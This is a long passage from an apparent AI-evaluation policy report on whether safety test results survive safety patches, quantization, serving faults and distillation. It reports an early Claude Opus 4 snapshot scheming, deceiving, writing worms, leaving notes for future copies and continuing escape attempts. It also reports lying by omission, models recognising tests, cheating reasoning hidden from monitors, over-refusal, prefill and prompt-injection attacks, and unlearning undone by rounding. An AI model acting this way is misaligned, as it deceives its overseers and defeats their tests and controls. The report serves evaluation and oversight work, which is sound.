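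A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous still holds if the model loses ability. There is little published evidence on how much ability models lose from safety patches, and what exists suggests that the loss can be small. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model on harmless conversation to undo the effects of insecure code. They found that it was not meaningfully less accurate than the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But one multiple-choice test covers very little of what a model can do.

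Lower scores can still mislead testers later. If a developer compared the next version with the patched one, the difference in their scores would partly reflect how often each model refuses. Comparing the helpful-only versions of both models avoids this.

### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's records for its model Claude Opus 4 show how much behaviour can change between a tested snapshot and the released model. Before the release in 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived at far higher rates than any other frontier model it had studied. When questioned afterwards, the snapshot sometimes doubled down on its deception. In some runs, it tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought that none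 of these attempts would have worked in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it advised Anthropic "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed Apollo's results largely to the snapshot obeying harmful instructions in its system prompt. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and never used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think the omission was the only cause of this obedience, and fixing the problem took several changes to the model's training.

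Afterwards, the model very rarely obeyed such instructions. When it did, the attacker had generally used both a harmful system prompt and an extensive prefill, which is text written as the beginning of the model's reply for the model to continue. In one test, a system prompt told the model to act as a medical app and sell sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

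Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits. That is reasonable evidence, and much better than assuming the fix had worked. But the advice against deployment was based on Apollo's tests, and the public record does not show whether the final model would have passed them. Anthropic made the fix and also judged whether its own tests were similar enough to Apollo's.

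Other fixes to the same model had mixed results:

- Prefill attacks worked very well on an early snapshot. Targeted training reduced this weakness to slightly more than in earlier models.
- If the model believed that it had already started a viable escape from Anthropic's servers, it would generally carry on. Anthropic added targeted training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model.
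- An early checkpoint sometimes repeated details from fictional stories about a misaligned AI, because about 150,000 transcripts from an Anthropic experiment had entered its pre-training data. Further training largely removed this habit, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment.

A rule that exempted all changes made for safety from retesting would have treated these fixes alike. Only tests after each fix could show which ones had worked.

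### Fixes with side effects

A successful fix may still damage other behaviour. During the training of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic saw two cases in which earlier versions lied by omission. In one, an automated auditor gave the model fake search results reporting that Anthropic, amid a scandal, had closed its interpretability team, which studies how models work inside. The model ignored these results, which the user could not see, and wrote a cheerful summary of the field from memory.

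Anthropic thought the most likely cause was a safety measure. It had trained the model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file the model reads, and the fake news probably looked like one to the model. To check, researchers broke the model's activations down into about 3 million features. During the fake search results, a feature linked to ignoring prompt injections was active, and so was one they interpreted as "holding back one's true thoughts". This supports Anthropic's explanation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic did not find the two cases particularly concerning in themselves and saw no evidence that the training had caused broader concealment. But the example suggests that teaching a model to distrust one kind of input can make it less honest in another setting.

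*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can make a model less safe than the version it started from. It cites an earlier experiment on account deletion, in which a model trained to resist attacks did worse than its base model. The paper attributes this to tests that record only whether a model refuses or complies, which cannot show whether an agent acting on a user's behalf stayed within the authority the user gave it. One experiment is weak support for a general claim, but the criticism of the tests is fair, because a patch can raise an agent's refusal rate while the agent starts to take steps that nobody authorised.

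An average can hide a similar problem. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in each of ten categories. After a patch, it refuses 99% in nine of them and 70% in the tenth. The average has risen to 96.1%, but the model now complies with harmful requests in the tenth category six times as often as before. Anthropic reports much milder but also mixed changes for Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, it resisted misuse better, took fewer risky actions on its own initiative and flattered users less, but it was slightly more susceptible to prefill attacks and to harmful system prompts. Anthropic had worked to remove the latter weakness from Opus 4.

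Good training examples can also teach a model bad behavior. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs at a time, each giving advice that was right in its own setting. For example, the model learned to tell scientists to keep their research data and share it with colleagues. The researchers then asked about settings where the same advice would be wrong, such as handling the personal data of mobile app users.

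| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex in farming and breeding | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data or open code | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

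Bakman and colleagues explain the effect by showing that the models represent the two kinds of question similarly, so training shifts both in the same direction. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. A developer that checked its training data for bad examples and then ran a general alignment test would have found nothing wrong.

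The researchers designed their examples to cause this effect. Each set taught essentially one behaviour, and the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. The experiment did not test a real safety patch, which would be more varied. But a safety patch also consists of good examples from a particular setting. If a developer taught a model to preserve evidence of wrongdoing, for instance, it would be worth checking whether the model had also started advising companies to keep customer records they should delete.

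General safety training may also fail to correct a specific fault. Bakman and colleagues mixed 500 to 4,000 general safety examples into the research-data training, and the privacy problem persisted. Adding examples of good answers about privacy substantially reduced the problem.

### Too many refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse legitimate ones. In short, single-question tests, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely refused harmless requests, but it did so noticeably more often than recent models. In about 1,800 longer simulated conversations, however, Anthropic saw little or no increase in excessive refusals compared with Opus 4.1, even though safety had improved a great deal.

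A model that refuses too much does not weaken any of the claims about safety, so it is no reason to repeat a capability assessment. But it can lead to further changes that do matter. Anthropic had trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back against users' false beliefs, but the model could come across as harsh. Opus 4.5 was trained similarly, with adjustments to make it gentler, and it scored lower on a test of resisting flattery, which Anthropic suggests may be due to the adjustments. Sonnet 5 gave slightly more of what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging or moralising.

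A developer could describe the adjustments to Opus 4.5 as part of its safety work, so an exemption for changes "made for safety" would need to exclude any change that loosens earlier safety training.

### Fixes that hide the fault

Retesting with the old questions can give a false pass, because some training suppresses a fault only where testers look for it. For example, when a system prompt asked the repaired GPT-4o for answers as Python text, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 800 answers per run. Without the prompt, a run of that size would contain no misaligned answers about 72% of the time.

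The 0.41% rate is low, and the repair clearly helped. The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, which could make hidden behaviour much more frequent. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a certain format. Adding an inoculation prompt in training that asked the model to adopt "an unexpected character" when role-playing almost eliminated this in most training runs, as long as the test used no system prompt. When the test included the same prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Prompts that shared only a few words with it, and even one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates.

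Test results can also mislead when the model recognises that it is being tested. Let a be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises as tests, b₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those, and b₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is B = a·b₁ + (1 − a)·b₀. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If safety training raises a from 10% to 50% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls from 9% to 5%. The model still misbehaves 10% of the time with real users, assuming it does not mistake them for testers.

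Recent models recognise many tests. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could identify many of its alignment scenarios as tests. Claude Sonnet 5 says it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and Anthropic believes that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

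Separating real improvement from test recognition requires an estimate of how the model would behave if it recognised fewer tests. Anthropic made such an estimate for Opus 4.5 using tools that examine the model's internal workings. The estimate suggested that a version much less aware of being tested would still behave substantially better than Opus 4.1, and only slightly worse than Opus 4.5 did in the tests. If so, most of the improvement over Opus 4.1 was real. Anthropic had also run an outside comparison on a preview version. It expected the final model to recognise tests slightly more often than the preview and score slightly better, so part of a gain between versions could come from test recognition.

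Whether a model recognizes a test also depends on how testers run the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which covers the same preview, found that the model did not often state outright that it was in a safety evaluation. It was more certain of this in scenarios about safety research, and when it answered without reasoning first. Comparing a model before and after a fix is therefore fair only if testers run both versions on the same scenarios with the same settings.

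Safety training may also remove the evidence that testers use. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing the plan down. A clean reasoning transcript is then weaker evidence that the model is not cheating. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) acknowledges a version of this problem by requiring companies to describe the limitations of their safety measures, such as when training on bad behaviour makes future cases harder to identify. Companies may also have to tell the EU's AI Office that a model's reasoning has become harder for people to read.

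### Which results survive

The effect of a safety change depends on which claim the old result supported.

| Claim | After safety training | After a new or changed filter outside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X. | The old result stands, provided that the helpful-only tests were sound and the update contains no other training. | The old result stands. |
| The model will not do X. | The developer needs new tests, including tests of behaviour that the training did not target. | The old result stands for the model itself. |
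| The safeguards stop users from getting X. | The developer needs new tests if refusals are part of the protection or if the model's answers now look different to the filters. | The developer needs new tests of the whole system. |

Anthropic could tolerate known weaknesses in Claude Opus 4's refusals because the protections its policy required against the most serious misuse were separate from the model's behaviour. A developer that relies on refusals for that protection has much more to recheck after safety training.

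### A safety patch under the EU Code

Under Measure 7.6, the main condition for a new assessment is that a change undermines the company's justification for accepting the model's risk. A patch that only lowers risk does not meet this condition. However, the measure's examples include a material change in propensities, without saying in which direction. Any refusal patch that works will change propensities, so on a literal reading the company would have to complete a full assessment before releasing it. It is probably better to read the example in light of the main condition and the Code's purpose of reducing risk, which would let the company release the patch without a full assessment first.

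This leaves a weakness, because a company that tests its patch thoroughly may find side effects that oblige it to reassess the model, while one that does not test has no grounds to believe anything is wrong. The Code's lighter tests partly make up for this, and its recitals stress the importance of continuously checking that safety measures work.

Developers often write patches because something has already gone wrong. If a serious incident triggers the reassessment, the company can release the patch first and finish the assessment afterwards, but if the patch itself is the trigger, the assessment has to come first. A company that wants to move fast will prefer to treat the incident as the trigger, which is the right choice in an emergency.

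Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company that concludes the risk is no longer acceptable must add safety measures and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The Code therefore does not exempt safety fixes from reassessment when the fault is most serious. But the company should still be able to reuse sound helpful-only results from the earlier assessment.

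A patched model also loses the exemption that unchanged models have from the six-monthly report. The company could still claim the exemption for models that are similarly safe or safer, but it would need to run some tests to say with confidence that it knows of no added risk.

### Options between exemption and a full retest

The first option is a targeted retest. The developer keeps the helpful-only results and checks the fix with reworded questions and prompts that resemble the original fault. It then runs a broad set of short behavioural tests to look for damage elsewhere. This could take days instead of a month, and it covers most of the problems described above.

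One objection is that a developer eager to release will tend to choose the obvious tests, while Bakman and colleagues' results show that damage can appear in a subject that nobody would have thought related. They explain this by the fact that training shifted similarly represented questions in the same way. Testers might therefore be able to look for the subjects that the patch moves most inside the model and test those first. That would require access to the weights, which many outside testers lack, and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models.

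Another option is to release first and test promptly afterwards, with a fixed deadline. This suits a hosted model with a serious fault, because the developer can monitor the new version and reverse it. OpenAI reversed its flattering GPT-4o update, but only after it had reached users. This option works badly if the developer has published the weights, since it cannot recall them. It also depends on the old version being clearly worse than a patch with unknown side effects, which is plausible if the model is harming people now, but much less so if the developer is correcting a minor fault in tone. Unless somebody enforces the deadline, testing can easily slip until the next release.

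A narrower rule would exempt only filters and other protections outside the weights. These cannot change the model's abilities or tendencies, so the old results about the model itself remain valid. But changing a filter can open a gap in protection, and some filters do more than block answers. After publishing its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed a safeguard on requests related to developing frontier AI models so that it passes the user to an Opus model instead. It also updated the card to match and deleted a footnote about alignment that no longer applied. Fable 5's weights had not changed, but some users were now talking to a different model. This rule could also encourage developers to add filters when retraining the model would be better, as it was for Opus 4's obedience to harmful instructions.

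Developers and regulators could also agree on the tests in advance. The Code already requires companies to describe the new or substantially changed safety measures they plan over the next six months. A company could attach a short list of tests to each kind of planned fix, and release the fix once the model passes. This would remove much of the argument about which tests to run at the moment when the pressure to release is greatest. Agreeing on tests in advance would not help with a fault that nobody foresaw, such as the missing dataset in the training of Claude Opus 4.

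## Does a compressed or differently served copy behave like the tested model?

A copy compressed to 8-bit weights mostly behaves like the tested model. Copies with 4-bit weights usually keep their skills, but some refuse far fewer harmful requests, and some regain knowledge that the developer had trained the model to forget. Even a copy with identical weights can behave differently if the serving software has a bug or the host has changed a setting.

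### Rounding one weight

Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers in a format called BF16. Quantization rounds them to a coarser grid. In the simplest scheme, each weight in a block moves to the nearest multiple of a step Δ = m / 2ᴺ⁻¹, where m is the largest absolute value in the block and N is the number of bits. If m is 0.8, a weight of 0.2373 becomes:

| Precision | Step | Stored value | Error |
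|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (BF16) | About 0.001 near this value | 0.2373 | Baseline |
| 8 bits | 0.00625 | 0.2375 | 0.0002 |
| 4 bits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0373 |

A layer of the network multiplies thousands of weights by its inputs and adds up the results. Storing the weights in fewer bits rounds some up and others down, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose one sum contains 4,096 weights with a typical size of 0.15, each multiplied by 1 or −1. The sum will typically be about 10, with a rounding error of about 0.12 (roughly 1%) at 8 bits and 1.8 (roughly 19%) at 4 bits. These errors pass through every later layer and can change the next word when two candidates are almost tied. A long calculation has more words than a one-letter answer, so it has more chances to go wrong.

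Practical methods lose less than this. GPTQ adjusts the weights layer by layer to compensate for the rounding, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most. Both use sample text to decide how.

The main 8-bit formats are FP8 (floating-point numbers) and INT8 (integers). With INT4, engineers usually round only the weights to 4 bits and keep the activations at 16 bits. NVFP4 and MXFP4 are 4-bit floating-point formats. MXFP4 is the native format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so their 4-bit version is the original. People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF files, labeled from Q8 down to Q2 for the approximate number of bits per weight.

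According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), storing Llama-3.1-70B at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 reduces the size of its weights from 140 GB, which requires at least two large chips, to 35 GB, which fits on one.

### How much ability a copy loses

The largest comparison, *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), covers more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On a set of harder reasoning tests, the quantized models kept about 99% of the original average score, and every one kept at least 96%. The loss in FP8 was smaller than the measurement noise. INT8 lowered scores by 1–3%, and INT4 was competitive with the 8-bit formats in many uses.

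Newer results for 8-bit copies agree. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compared one model in FP8 and BF16 on 32 tests. FP8 did better on 17 and worse on 15, and the average difference was 0.06 percentage points. The developers left out an instruction-following test because the two copies returned empty answers at different rates, 11.7% for FP8 and 10.3% for BF16.

Losses at 4 bits depend more on the task. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) collected published results for mid-size models. INT4 copies lost 0.43–1.43 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) converted Llama-3.1-8B to NVFP4 and found a similar pattern, with losses of 1.3 points on MMLU and 3.8 on GSM8K. It concluded that a small loss on one knowledge test is not enough to approve a 4-bit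 copy for mathematics or code.

These losses do not undermine a finding that a model cannot do something dangerous, as long as the developer tested the full-precision version. Testing only the compressed copy is riskier. A developer that tests the 4-bit copy it serves to customers and then publishes the 16-bit weights may have underestimated the published model's score by a few points, which matters if the score was close to a threshold.

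### Refusals can fall while quality holds

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a team could skip safety tests on a quantized copy that still writes well. He compared 45 quantized copies of six models, each of at most about 7 billion parameters, with their high-precision baselines. He looked for copies whose quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or 5 in borderline cases, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points.

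| Format | Copies | Quality held, refusals fell | Rejected after all safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, Q8 to Q5 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GGUF, Q4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GGUF, Q3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GGUF, Q2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 5 |

In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8 points higher on text quality than the original, but its refusal rate was 68 points lower. The format mattered as much as the number of bits, since GGUF's Q4 copies did far better than the AWQ and GPTQ copies. This may be because AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to tune the compression, and that text is often general material such as Wikipedia, with few refusals to preserve.

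Kadadekar also looked inside the models for a way to predict which copies would fail. The direction in the activations linked to refusal had barely moved in any copy, and the neurons most active on harmful requests absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but neither measurement identified the dangerous copies. Failing copies opened their refusals in more varied ways, and a score based on this worked better. It flagged all ten copies in the third column and cleared 23 of the 45. Kadadekar set the score's cut-off on the same copies, so other teams would have to recalibrate it.

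He worked alone, used AI models as judges and asked only single questions. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and did not change the verdict on any of the dangerous copies. The size of the models he tested is a bigger limitation. *MOMAT* (2026) quantized two Llama 2 models to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose by 4.4 and 3.0 percentage points on two test sets, while the 13-billion-parameter model's rate fell slightly. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that a frontier model would lose 68 points. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models refuse more.

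A check for capability gains alone, such as the one in OpenAI's footnote on quantized models, would miss all of these drops in refusals.

### Rounding can undo unlearning

Compression can also restore an ability that the developer tried to remove. In machine unlearning, developers fine-tune a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or hazardous biology, while keeping the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six unlearning methods to 7-billion-parameter models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then compressed the models by rounding their weights (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*).

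To measure what remained, they gave each model the opening of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text. They also asked questions about the content. For comparison, they tested a model whose training had left out the material in question. These are the text-matching scores for the novels with one of the methods, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
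|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearning looked complete, because the model matched the novels' text no better than a model that had never seen it. After rounding to 4 bits, it scored 89% as high as the original model did at 4 bits. Rounding did not raise the score of the model trained without the novels, so the knowledge must still have been in the unlearned weights. Across the unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other skills, the average share of knowledge retained rose from 21% at full precision to 83% at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as simple rounding.

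The questions separated the models less clearly. At 4 bits, the unlearned model scored 34.6, the original 36.8 and the model trained without the novels 24.1.

The cause is the step size, Δ. Suppose unlearning moves the weight in the earlier example from 0.2373 to 0.2420. At 8 bits, the stored value changes from 0.2375 to 0.24375. At 4 bits, both weights round to 0.2, so the edit disappears. An edit of size d that is smaller than Δ changes the stored value with a probability of about d/Δ, which here is 75% at 8 bits and 5% at 4 bits.

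Developers keep unlearning edits small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Popular unlearning benchmarks use a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less, while Meta used up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ to train Llama 3 8B. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after standard unlearning, more than 99.9% of the weights round to the same 4-bit value as before. The 4-bit copies of the original and unlearned models are therefore almost identical.

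Rounding also reversed the side effects of unlearning. In the table's example, the model's score on related material it was supposed to keep rose from 33.7 at full precision to 51.3 at 4 bits. A team that compared only general quality would have preferred the 4-bit copy, in which the unlearning had failed.

Refusal training could in principle disappear in the same way, because some of the preference training that teaches refusals changes the weights by as little as a ten-thousandth. This might explain part of Kadadekar's results, although he found that the refusal direction survived, which is some evidence against this explanation.

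Results on news and novels may not carry over to weapons knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also tested RMU, a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, on the novels, and its text-matching score rose from 14.2 to 50.5 after 4-bit rounding. But their RMU model scored zero on the related material it was supposed to keep, even before rounding, so this is weak evidence about how a well-tuned version would behave.

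### Attempts to make unlearning survive

One approach is to make the edits large enough to survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted material. In the example in the table, this cut the 4-bit score on the unwanted material from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on material to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another unlearning method, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the edits in a few layers for the same reason, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses LoRA.

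Other methods try to reduce the effect of rounding. *QUAIL* requires the model's output scores to change by at least a set margin. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can change slightly without weakening the unlearning, so that it probably survives rounding too.

Some unlearning methods have held up under compression. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the text-matching score for the novels stayed below 1 at 4 bits, and the score for news rose only from 1.1 to 5.8. The result most relevant to dangerous capabilities comes from *KUDA* (2026), whose method held up at both 8 and 4 bits on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. But both results come from the researchers who developed the methods.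 A developer that relies on unlearning to claim that a model cannot do something should run its own tests on a 4-bit copy, especially before publishing the weights, because anyone with the weights can make such a copy.

Researchers have also shown that an attacker can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

### Faults in serving the same model

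In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to its infrastructure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, the system sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
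- On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip.

The third fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's next-word probabilities used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler ran some operations at 32 bits, so two parts of the program could pick different words as the most probable. Sometimes the most probable word was dropped from consideration. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. When engineers fixed the mismatch in August 2025, they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a faulty shortcut for finding the most probable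 words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's tests did not catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average score. If misrouted requests scored 50 points lower on some test and made up 0.8% of all requests, the average would fall by only 0.4 points. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system.

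The postmortem covers answer quality and does not discuss refusals. But whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its response, so a bug that drops the most probable word could plausibly turn an occasional refusal into an answer. Changes to how a system handles its input can weaken refusals. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found this in systems that condense a long input before the model answers, and found that correcting the condensed version could restore the refusals.

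### One open model, many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can each run the model in their own way. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 24 providers offering at least one DeepSeek model on one listing site and found large differences in speed, maximum input length and error handling. They did not compare the quality of the answers. They work for the company that runs the site, which benefits from comparisons between hosts.

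*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on different hosts, using the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Over 32 runs per host, the median score was 93.3% at several hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, that ignored the requested reasoning level and always used "medium". After a fix, Azure also scored 93.3%.

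A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares hosts with its own reference copy of the official weights. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. For GLM-5.2, hosts with the strictest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less on hard science questions, because the model reached the limit before it had finished reasoning. On a tool-use test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference.

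Tool use is fragile because the model was trained on one exact format for calling tools, which each host has to reproduce. For Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using versions with updated chat templates, which put messages and tool calls in the format the model needs. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores that users reported for another Kimi model to wrong settings for how the model picks the next word.

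These faults mostly make a model weaker, which is a bigger problem for outside testers who use an open model through a commercial host than for the developer. A tester who had used Azure before the fix would have underestimated gpt-oss-120b's ability. Safety test results may vary too. The newsletter writer ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that security test results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 points or more between set-ups.

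### What to retest at each precision

| Copy | Results that carry over | Short retest |
|---|---|---|
| Same precision, new hardware, software or host | All, once the copy matches a reference | Settings, output limits, tool calls, a few long tasks |
| 8 bits | Capability results; refusals probably | A sample of harmful requests |
| 5 or 6 bits | Capability results, with less evidence | A larger sample of harmful requests |
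| 4 bits | "Cannot" claims that do not rely on unlearning | Refusals in the exact format used; any knowledge the developer tried to remove |
| 3 bits or fewer | "Cannot" claims that do not rely on unlearning | All safety behaviour |

The evidence that 8-bit copies match the tested model is strong for ability but weaker for refusals, where it comes mainly from a few small models. At 4 bits, a passing result for one format does not show that another would pass, since results differed between GGUF and GPTQ. The first column of results also assumes that the developer tested a helpful-only version, so that refusals did not lower the original score.

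Each of these retests can be done in less than a month. Kimi's set of six checks for hosts, which covers settings, images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding, takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. It contains no safety tests, but adding a few hundred harmful requests with short answers would take little extra time. Even without a full statistical comparison of two endpoints, that many requests are enough to catch a 20-point fall in refusals, but not a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

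A developer that keeps its weights private can avoid much of the problem by running its safety tests on the copies it serves. A developer that publishes its weights cannot test every copy others make, but it can test the common 4-bit formats before release.

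## Do test results carry over to distilled smaller models?

If testers find that a large model lacks a dangerous ability, its smaller versions usually lack it too, although some newer or specialised small models have beaten larger ones on tests of dangerous skills. Findings about behaviour carry over much less reliably. A distilled model has its own weights and training, whereas a quantized copy keeps a rounded form of the tested weights.

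### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A typical run has five steps:

1. The developer chooses a student, often a smaller model that has already gone through pre-training.
2. Engineers collect prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and ordinary conversations.
3. The teacher answers the prompts, and the engineers discard answers that are wrong or unwanted.
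4. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the remaining answers more probable.
5. The developer trains the student further, for example with reinforcement learning and safety training.

A developer that runs the teacher itself can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities (p) of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 (q). The training loss is Σ p·ln(p/q), about 0.12 here, and it reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A student that sees only text learns at each step from the single word the teacher wrote, so it needs more examples to learn the same thing.

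The prompts and the filtering determine much of what the student learns. The student can also score higher than the teacher, because it has its own pre-training and later training.

### What developers disclose

Large developers sell cheaper, faster models under names such as "mini", "flash" and "haiku". Their published documents rarely state whether these models are distilled, though outsiders often assume they are. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to Pro's card for the training data, but does not give the model's size or mention distillation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 lists data "generated internally" among the training sources, but does not explain whether larger Claude models wrote it.

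A model's name is also a poor guide to which model it was based on. Google based Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, so each is most closely related to another Flash model, not a larger one.

DeepSeek has been more open. *R1dacted* (2025) lists six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released alongside it. Four are built on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama models, and they range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

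### The presumption that a smaller model is safer

Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached none of the company's capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Because Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", Google DeepMind relied on Pro's results and approved Flash for release. In a footnote on derived models, OpenAI makes a similar presumption for distilled copies of models below its High threshold.

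There are good reasons not to repeat every test on a smaller distilled model. A model with fewer weights can store fewer rare facts, and work on biological weapons depends on many of them. A distilled model also usually copies the larger one imperfectly. Repeating expert trials for every size would leave a company with fewer people to examine its strongest model.

The EU's Code of Practice bases its rules for "similarly safe or safer" models on the presumption that test results carry over. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which advises companies and governments on managing AI risk, gave an example using Anthropic's models in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). In his example, a company might train Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once, from largest to smallest. He said that if the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, most of the work falls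 on Opus and very little on Sonnet and Haiku.

The example works only if Opus is at least as capable as the others in every dangerous domain, and if all three have similar safeguards. Developers' own documents describe exceptions to both conditions.

### Small models that match larger ones

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, when it still sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Its larger models at the time, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, were at ASL-3. Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots of Haiku, including helpful-only versions, rather than assuming it belonged at a lower level. It reported results for the snapshot that scored highest on most tests.

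On one long virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, against 0.60 for Sonnet 4, an older model from a larger class. On a second virology task, it scored only 0.17, against Sonnet 4's 0.58. On the hardest part of a test of evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, it scored 0.5, against Sonnet 4.5's 0.42. It solved 15 of 32 professional-level hacking challenges, against Sonnet 4's 22. Anthropic judged that the results as a whole ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards and released the model at ASL-2.

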